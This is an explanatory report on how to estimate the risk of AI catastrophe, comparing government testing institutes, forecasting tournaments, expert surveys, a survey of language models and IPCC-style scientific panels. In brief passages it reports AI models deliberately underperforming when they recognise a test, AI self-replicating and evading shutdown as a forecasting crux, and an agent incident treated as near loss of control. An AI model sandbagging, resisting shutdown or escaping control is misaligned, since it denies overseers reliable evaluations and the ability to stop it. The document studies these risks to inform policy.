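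CAISI's recent history makes political pressure look like a more serious objection. In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (SC Media, *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*). In May, the Commerce Department deleted an announcement that Google, xAI and Microsoft would submit models for testing (Reuters, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). By October, the administration had renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to The Information (cited in Reuters, *US AI testing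 agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

Critics fear that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). More influence would be useful, because CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced the model offline earlier in 2026, but Transformer reports that its evaluations had little effect on the decision. However, an estimate that only the White House sees can't help anyone else compare developers, and outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had changed it.

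Legislation could partly protect an institute by fixing its duties, its director's term and its right to publish. The bill in the House would at least write CAISI into law. NRC commissioners have fixed terms, but President Trump dismissed one in 2025. Britain's institute has had fewer such problems, although Computer Weekly reported that peers asked whether it could keep up its momentum after the government abolished its parent department.

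British ministers defend voluntary access by pointing out that it has mostly worked, and say they will legislate if it stops working. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was less satisfied, noting in September that AISI has no statutory power and that regulators can neither test models before release nor block dangerous ones (ITPro, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). When the government promised stronger protections in October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). AISI's difficulty over Mythos 5.1 supports the critics, because an institute is most likely to lose voluntary access to the most important models.

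The Commons committee proposed dividing the work in a way that would also ease some of the political pressure. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, AISI would provide the evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. AISI then wouldn't have to enforce rules against the companies whose cooperation it needs.

Governments also have an interest in the success of their own AI companies. The US Commerce Department exists largely to promote economic growth, and a high public risk estimate could hurt American developers without slowing Chinese ones. Britain has less to protect because the largest developers are American, but it wants their investment. OpenAI and Anthropic are providing up to £200 million in model credits to a new British government laboratory for biosecurity. The laboratory is separate from AISI, but the same government is responsible for both.

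This bias may be smaller than a developer's, since a government would also have to deal with a disaster. Institutes in several countries could reduce it further by separately estimating the risk from the same model and publishing the results together. AISI and CAISI already have an agreement to share research and testing. But a UN scientific panel has found that most states lack the expertise to take part. American officials would also still have considerable influence over which models the other countries could see.

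## How far can forecasters and expert surveys be trusted?

None of the three government institutes publishes a probability of an AI catastrophe, but forecasters and surveyed experts do, and their answers differ widely. In a 2022 exercise run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The same non-profit ran several of the other exercises relevant here.

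### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI and other dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts, then revised them while working in teams and writing out their reasons.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, describes two main questions. One was how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The median answers for 2100 were 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts. The other was how likely AI was to cause extinction or reduce the population below 5,000:

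| Extinction from AI, median answer | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction, and if it doesn't happen, their forecasts for 2100 can't be scored until then. For dates after 2030, the Institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and they scored higher the more accurate those predictions were.

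Reciprocal scoring has some support, because people who do well at it also tend to do well on short-range questions. But it may partly reward knowing one's colleagues. Superforecasters outscored the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so their higher scores may not show much about their judgement of AI. High scorers in both groups gave lower risk estimates, but the top fifth of AI experts was only five people.

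Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in months of debate, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of embarrassing feedback. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

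### Sceptics and the concerned

Perhaps the tournament's participants hadn't engaged with each other for long enough. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk (nine of them superforecasters) and 11 experts who were very concerned about it. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned group spent 31. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that each group could summarise the other's arguments well by the end.

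The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants didn't attribute their changes to the discussion.

The two groups also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI could replicate itself and avoid being shut down. But the Institute expected the answer to a top crux to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point, so in 2030 they will probably still disagree about the risk by 2100.

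Both groups thought powerful AI was likely, with median estimates of around 90% that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. They disagreed about how quickly the consequences would follow. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force determining the future in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, major population decline and widespread misery, while the concerned group gave 40%. The risk estimates for 2100 alone would therefore make the sceptics seem far less worried about AI than they were.

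### AI researchers, and a panel that answers every month

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI had far more participants but required less of each one. Its organisers asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The question had no end date, so two researchers who expected the same events could give different answers if one was thinking about this century and the other about the next thousand years.

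The median and the mean differ so much because a minority gave very high answers. If five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%, their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%. Both are correct, so a journalist can write a frightening or a reassuring headline from the same survey by choosing which one to report.

The Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) fixes several of these problems. In June 2025 it began monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. Its 339 experts answer precisely defined questions and earn more if their forecasts are accurate (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

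In May and June 2026, the Institute asked the panel about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, with separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table compares the experts' medians, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), with the tournament's answers for a catastrophe of the same size.

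| Who answered | Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | None | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | None | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk with rapid progress. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

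Combining the two scenarios into one estimate requires the probability of each. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert gave "rapid" progress a 23% chance, but the survey had asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to see it as rapid, would have given the same answer. The specialists had misread their own question, and newspaper readers would probably misread it too. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after critics pointed out the problem, according to a comment thread on its *Introducing LEAP*.

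### A Delphi study of 24 risks

In a Delphi study, participants answer a survey anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds in late 2025 with 272 experts, who judged 24 kinds of AI risk over the following five years. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

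The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of being catastrophic if organisations and governments carried on as usual. AI with dangerous capabilities was highest, at 21.5%. Assuming pragmatic mitigations, they still gave five risks a more than 10% chance of being catastrophic. These figures are averages across the panel rather than medians, so a few very high answers could have raised them.

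These figures look too high next to LEAP's. The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The experts also thought that if such an event happened, there was a one in four chance it would come by 2031, which implies a chance of roughly 16% by that year. Yet the Delphi panel gave a higher chance to at least two of its 24 risks individually: dangerous capabilities, and competition between AI developers or states (16.6%). The Delphi study used the same financial threshold as LEAP, but its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high.

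Part of the explanation may be that the Delphi panel also counted intangible harms. The format may also have contributed, because experts had to divide their probability among five levels of severity, and people who are unsure tend to spread it fairly evenly over the options they see. Someone with no idea would give "catastrophic" 20%. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise beliefs and aren't calibrated frequencies, and that small changes in the scale could move a risk across the 10% threshold. The study's ranking of the risks is probably more useful than its probabilities.

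### A conditional estimate for pandemics

In 2025, the Institute posed a narrower question, asking 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, but fell back to about 0.4% if the models also had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory.

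A conditional estimate like this is much easier to use than a probability of doom by 2100. Testers can check whether a model has reached the stated capability, and policymakers can see which precautions the experts expect to work. Modellers can also use such judgements as inputs when estimating the harm from a particular system.

However, that capability alone may not account for the increase from 0.3% to 1.5%. A forecaster who imagines an AI that matches top virologists in 2028 will probably also imagine better AI in general, more people using it and more copies freely available. Some of the extra risk may come from those changes, so a developer that removed only the virology skill might not bring the risk all the way back to 0.3%.

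### Do 241 language models agree?

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 survey's question, five times at each available setting. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of the human researchers.

This should not be treated as a consensus of 241 experts, because the models learned from much of the same text, which probably included the published surveys. They referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like in 18% of their explanations. Training models to give acceptable answers could also have pushed them towards a moderate figure.

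Shared errors quickly reduce the value of extra opinions. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of r, then n models are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a hypothetical correlation of 0.5, 241 models are worth about two independent ones, and adding another thousand would make almost no difference.

Kauk also found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher risk estimates, with the typical estimate rising from 7.0% for the cheapest to 13.2% for the most expensive. This could mean that more capable models assess the danger more accurately, but they might only be better at reproducing what worried researchers have written. Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimates. It would be more informative to keep published estimates out of a model's training data, as Kauk suggests, and check whether its estimate is still around 10%. Even then, the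 developers would have trained the model, so its estimate could hardly count as an independent assessment of them.

### What the first results show

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other tests of AI, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

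These four results are closer to one surprise than to four, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI progress would have gotten all of them wrong. Both groups, however, overestimated progress in climate technology. They expected green hydrogen to be cheaper and carbon capture to be much more widespread than they turned out to be. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

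Forecasts of AI progress have continued to look slow. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

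If AI is advancing faster than forecasters expected, they should probably raise their estimates of catastrophe, but this wouldn't bring the superforecasters anywhere near 10%. When the Institute asked them after the 2022 tournament to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070, their median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. They disagree with the concerned group mostly about what such AI would do, and the benchmark results aren't direct evidence about that.

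In the tournament, the most accurate forecasters on short-run questions disagreed about the long run. The correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk was close to zero, so a reader can't determine how large the risk is by following the people with the best records.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that then didn't happen. That rule would always give extinction a probability of zero, so its success over three years is no reason to trust it about catastrophes. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of a forecaster who scores well by expecting the world to change slowly. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions with short deadlines. There is little good evidence on whether that skill extends to forecasts decades ahead, as *Is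 it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* points out, citing a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't use these numbers at all. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways:

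- From past cases, as insurers do with car accidents. But nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction from AI.
- From a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has such a theory for AI.
- From personal judgement, which people can trust if the forecaster has a good record.

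Narayanan and Kapoor think the third also fails, because a forecaster's track record is almost no evidence of how well they judge very rare events. Suppose an event has a one-in-a-million chance of happening and a forecaster says 1%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster loses the negative natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. If the event doesn't happen, this forecaster loses only about 0.01. Saying 60% instead of 70% for an ordinary event that does happen adds 0.15 to the loss, about 15 times as much. A forecaster could therefore overestimate rare dangers by a factor of 10,000 and still get a better overall score than others by predicting elections slightly more accurately. In a similar example, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to detect such an error.

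Under the same rule, the penalty for the opposite error has no limit, so someone who gives 0% to an event that happens can never recover. An unsure forecaster therefore has a reason to round up. Averaging many forecasts doesn't fix this if they all err in the same direction. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government must justify restricting what people may do, and that a forecaster's guess of 3% isn't a justification. They don't object to forecasts of AI milestones, where people can build up a record. Narayanan also co-authored the LEAP paper.

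One can accept nearly all of this and still think governments need probabilities. A minister who declines to restrict AI is also making a judgment about how large the risk is. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, a point a reader raised in a comment on the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a 15% risk is about a thousand times too high to call optimistic, which suggests that they also have a rough number in mind.

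Unreliable estimates can be good enough for some decisions. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and a precaution would cut its probability by a tenth. If the precaution costs $100 million, it is worth buying when the risk is above 0.01%. The tournament's superforecasters (2.13%) and AI experts (12%) both put the risk above that. If the precaution costs $50 billion, the risk has to be above 5%, so the decision depends on which group is right. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the $100 million precaution, since they favour policies that make sense across a range of estimates. Their argument is strongest against costly restrictions that only a high estimate would justify.

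Another reader raised a problem that more accurate forecasters wouldn't solve. A forecaster may give a low probability because they expect governments to act. If governments then read the low figure and do nothing, the figure no longer applies. Asking forecasters for the risk both with and without stated precautions, as in the pandemic study, at least makes this assumption explicit.

### Who answers the questions

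Some forecasters work for developers, so forecasters as a group are less independent than they look. Murphy and colleagues invited technical staff at frontier AI companies because policymakers would want to consult them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of their panellists may hold positions in organisations with commercial interests in AI. The experts answered anonymously, which protects them from employer pressure but makes it harder for readers to check whether company staff gave lower risk estimates. A panellist can also own shares in a developer without working there, so asking about employers wouldn't reveal every conflict of interest.

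LEAP is somewhat reassuring, because differences between its four groups of experts were small and rarely statistically significant. But LEAP's early surveys were mostly about progress and adoption, not catastrophe. Developers' staff might forecast mathematics scores honestly and still find it hard to believe that their own work could kill a tenth of humanity.

People who study AI risk also usually chose the subject because they already thought it was important. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a similar bias among forecasters, whose community overlaps with effective altruism. Recruitment can make this bias worse. For the 2023 collaboration, the concerned experts were referred by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded the project. That was reasonable for a study of disagreement, but the 20% figure therefore comes from a group that the organisers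 chose for being worried.

Selection also occurs when people decide whether to reply. Suppose 200 of 1,000 experts put the risk at 20% and the other 800 put it at 1%, so the true average is 4.8%. If 40% of the more worried experts answer a survey but only 10% of the others do, each group sends 80 replies and the survey average is 10.5%. For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues listed 1,640 potential panellists from industry, and 57 of them completed at least one survey. They reweighted the answers to match the experts they had set out to study, and their main results didn't change. The reweighting corrects for traits like career stage, but not for how worried people were before being invited.

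Including people with different starting points is a partial remedy. The Institute does this better than most by reporting the estimates of superforecasters and several kinds of expert separately. A scientific panel could go further by requiring its members to explain their disagreements in a joint text.

### From the world to one company

A LEAP forecast covers AI from every developer, so a regulator couldn't use even a perfectly reliable one to judge whether Anthropic or Google poses more risk. The pandemic study comes closer to allowing that comparison, because its forecast is conditional on AI reaching a level of capability that testers can look for in a particular model. But the 1.5% figure is the risk to the whole world once any developer's AI reaches that level.

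Forecasters could answer questions about a named developer instead. The Institute might ask for the probability that, within two years, someone will use a particular model, with the safeguards its developer has announced, to cause an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. It could then ask the same question about a competitor's model.

The answers might be more useful than the disagreement over extinction suggests. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 0.01% for the first model and 0.03% for the second, while another says 1% and 3%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 100, but they agree that the second model is three times as dangerous. The harder problem is that most forecasters would know only what each developer had published, so a company that hid a serious gap in its safeguards could get a lower estimate than one that had disclosed a minor gap.

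## Can a scientific panel like the IPCC judge the risk?

Forecasters whose estimates differ by a factor of ten don't have to resolve the disagreement. Members of a scientific panel write a text together, so they have to work out what they agree on and how sure they are. The best-known such panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988. Two newer bodies try to do something similar for AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other.

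### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Governments agree on an outline and, along with some observer organisations, nominate authors. A bureau of scientists elected by governments chooses among the nominees. Outside experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. Governments also comment separately on the summary for policymakers. For the 2021 volume on physical science, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 works and received 78,007 review comments.

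Government delegates then go through the summary line by line, with authors in the room, until they agree on every sentence. The authors can reject a change that contradicts the underlying chapters, which governments accept as a whole and don't edit.

The main benefit of this procedure is that a government can't easily dismiss a sentence it has approved. The drawback is that governments can remove material. In 2014 they removed from one summary the figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the full report kept them. A table comparing AI companies would be just as sensitive, and the United States and China, whose companies make nearly all the leading models, would help decide whether to keep it.

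The procedure is also slow. An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

### Words with numbers attached

IPCC authors describe uncertainty in two ways. The first is likelihood, the probability of an outcome. Each term has a fixed range, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues set out in a 2010 guidance note for authors:

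| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The second is confidence, which describes how well supported a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They combine these ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. They usually give a likelihood only when confidence is high.

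Separating likelihood from confidence would help in assessing AI risk. When Anthropic rates something "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", it seems to be giving both, but it has no published scale for either.

The IPCC's likelihood scale, however, would work badly for catastrophes because it is too coarse at low probabilities. Righetti estimated that AI could raise the yearly probability of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. The IPCC's scale calls both figures "exceptionally unlikely", so the risk could rise almost sevenfold without any change in the wording. A scale for AI should probably have steps of a factor of ten, like the US nuclear regulator's colour-coded scale.

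Readers also misread the IPCC's probability terms. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people what probability they thought sentences from the 2007 report conveyed. The answers were too close to 50%. People took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the IPCC intended and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one, and many did so even with the official table of definitions in front of them. Their answers also varied with their politics and their views on climate change. They were more accurate when the sentence itself included the numerical range. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern across 24 countries and 17 languages in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*.

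If people read statements about AI in the same way, a panel that called a catastrophe "very unlikely" would alarm them more than it meant to. The panel could easily print "less than 1 in 1,000 a year" next to the words.

### What consensus leaves out

In 2007, the IPCC projected that sea levels would rise by 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s. This range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica. *The Rapid Disintegration of Projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) reports that new observations had undermined the IPCC authors' confidence in their ice-sheet models, and that they couldn't agree on a replacement. The IPCC disclosed the omission in its summary and wrote that it couldn't exclude larger rises. But the top of the 2001 range was 88 cm, so a reader who looked only at the range would have thought the outlook had improved.

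Leaving a term out of a sum gives the same total as setting it to zero, and few experts would have chosen zero as their best guess here.

Requiring consensus can similarly distort a probability estimate. Suppose 30 members of a 40-member panel put the yearly risk of some catastrophe at 0.1%, and the other ten put it at 5%. The average is about 1.3%, and the minority's estimates account for more than nine-tenths of it. All 40 members can agree that the risk is at least 0.1%, so a consensus text might contain only that. The statement would be true, but a government that planned for 0.1% would be badly underprepared if the minority was right. Dropping unusually low estimates does less harm. If the ten dissenters had said 0.001% instead of 5%, the average would have been 0.075%, close to the majority's figure.

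Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013) that climate scientists in general value restraint and scepticism so highly that they tend to underestimate how fast or severe changes will be.

Other evidence counts against a general bias of this kind. The 2007 report overstated one danger, claiming without a proper scientific source that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 past projections of global temperature with later observations. Ten matched, and 14 did after allowing for differences between the assumed and actual drivers of warming, such as greenhouse gases. Scientists seem to have done well on average warming, where they understood the physics, and worse on ice sheets, where they didn't. An AI catastrophe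 looks much more like the ice sheets, because how one would happen also seems poorly understood.

The IPCC has since found a better way to handle such cases. In 2021, it gave a likely range for sea-level rise and added that it couldn't rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 if emissions were very high. It marked the higher figure as low confidence. Governments could then plan for the extreme case without the panel having to agree on its probability.

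The glacier error also helped prompt an outside review by the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies. In *Climate Change Assessments* (2010), the Council judged the IPCC successful overall but criticised some authors for expressing high confidence in vague or poorly supported statements. It also recommended a conflict-of-interest policy, which the IPCC adopted in 2011, more than 20 years after its founding.

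### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio's first panel produces the *International AI Safety Report*. Britain commissioned it after hosting the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and the UK government (2025) agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the report has a permanent international home. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. About 30 countries and several international organisations nominate an advisory panel, which comments on drafts, but the writers decide the final text. They published two short updates in late 2025 because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report.

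Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the organisations that reviewed the report. Their staff can catch mistakes that outsiders would miss, but they are commenting on text about their own employers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes catastrophic risks in words. It reports substantial uncertainty about how much AI increases the real-world risk from biological and chemical weapons, given the practical barriers to making them (Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*). It also reports that current systems lack the capabilities needed for loss of control but are improving in relevant areas.

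### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to the UN's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for its 40 places. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates. Secretary-General António Guterres then proposed a list, and the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 to three-year terms. No more than two members may share a nationality.

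Governments have much less control over the UN's scientific panel on AI than over the IPCC, because neither they nor the UN approves its findings. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that developing countries wanted governments to have more say, while richer countries strongly opposed giving governments any way to influence the panel. Unable to agree, governments passed a vague resolution that didn't settle how the panel would make its rules. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested a compromise in which an advisory council could review the annual report and add footnotes, so that governments could record their objections without changing the findings.

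The UN panel's members must disclose their interests and promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. But Tucker, Dignum and colleagues point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that the panel published neither these declarations nor the size of the donations it received with its first report. The donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which is private and gets its money from the technology industry. Tucker and colleagues don't consider this evidence of capture. They recommend publishing each member's interests, as the European Medicines Agency does. The IPCC keeps its authors' disclosures confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

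One reason for concern is that four of the 40 members have their main job at a big American technology company. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. This is one outlet's investigation, but the panel could answer such claims more easily if its members' declarations were public.

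| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | A bureau of scientists, mostly from governments' nominees | The chair and secretariat | The Secretary-General proposes; the General Assembly appoints |
| Governments' role | Approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers, who comment | Appoint the members; don't approve findings |
| Conflict rules | Confidential disclosure; a committee reviews it | Procedures agreed by the chair and advisory panel | Disclosure required; declarations unpublished as of July 2026 |
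| Main funding | Voluntary contributions, mostly from governments | UK government | UN support; three governments and a private fund |
| Time per full report | Six to seven years | About a year | Three months for the first; yearly after that |
| Likelihood words with fixed percentages | Yes | No | No |

### Why neither gives a probability

Neither AI body gives a probability of catastrophe. In its preliminary report of 1 July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". That wording is compatible with a probability of one in a million or one in two. The panel wrote that AI was lowering the expertise needed to develop biological weapons, but it couldn't yet say with confidence how large this risk is. Its mandate excludes military uses, so it can't assess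 the risk from states' own weapons programmes.

According to The National, Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, said it had been deliberately cautious and had included only findings with broad scientific consensus. That rule excludes almost any single estimate of the risk, because the estimates of experts and superforecasters are so far apart. The panel also summarises existing research, which contains few estimates other than those from surveys and from models of particular routes to harm.

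However, the panel reported forecasters' numbers on economic growth. It cited a survey of economists, AI researchers, policy specialists and superforecasters, whose median forecast for annual US productivity growth was about 1.2% by 2030, or about 2% with rapid AI progress. It also described other forecasts that differed by a factor of ten. It could have reported estimates of catastrophic risk in the same way, giving the range and the reasons for disagreement without endorsing any figure.

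Tucker and colleagues make a similar complaint. The panel's mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus, but it published a "broad consensus" and noted only that no member had to endorse every point. They want the panel to present competing views separately and to use calibrated language. The IPCC's rules allow calibrated language without a probability, and a minister would learn more from "limited evidence, low agreement" than from "may".

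Tucker and colleagues also think the panel gives too much attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and that this mirrors the research interests of its prominent members. This criticism and the worry that consensus makes scientists too cautious could both be true. The members' interests could determine which risks get attention, while the consensus rule tones down what the panel writes about them.

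Several members have also warned against dramatic language. At an event in September, Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful" (The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*). Barral's employer benefits if people worry less about AI, but Ressa, who doesn't work for a developer, made much the same point. Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate" from the evidence, where experts still disagree. Most catastrophic risk is probably in the second category, so a panel that reports only what scientists know will leave most of it out.

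### How far the climate comparison holds

Climate scientists work largely with public evidence. Dozens of groups run the same set of experiments on their models and publish the results, so any reviewer can check whether the IPCC has summarised them fairly. AI developers, however, hold most of the important evidence on their own systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI acknowledges that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share.

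The panel therefore has to rely on the companies too. Much of its evidence on AI and cybersecurity comes from Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. Mozilla provides some outside support. It fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, after it began using advanced models, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel can't criticise developers' self-assessment and then use their evidence without explaining how it corrects for bias. A simple improvement would be to label each finding with who produced the evidence and whether anyone outside the company had reproduced it.

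AI models may also recognise a test and deliberately do worse on it, as the panel warns. Climate scientists don't have this problem, because a glacier melts at the same rate whether or not they are measuring it.

The evidence also goes out of date quickly. The panel cites research showing that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, it would grow three- to eightfold during a one-year report cycle and, if the trend lasted, more than a thousandfold over a six-year IPCC cycle.

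The UN panel tried to keep up with events by publishing a short brief on the Hugging Face attack about ten weeks later, on 21 September. Bengio said researchers had long warned that humans could lose control of an AI system if its goals were misaligned, it was capable enough to pursue them and nothing around it stopped it from doing so. "This summer, all three came together in a real system," he added, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Seven months earlier, the other body Bengio leads had judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities needed for humans to lose control of them.

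The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because they use different definitions of loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The UN panel defines it as a situation in which humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. OpenAI did eventually stop its agents, so the attack doesn't meet the first definition, but it comes much closer to meeting the second. Two estimates of the probability of "loss of control" could therefore differ because of the definitions alone.

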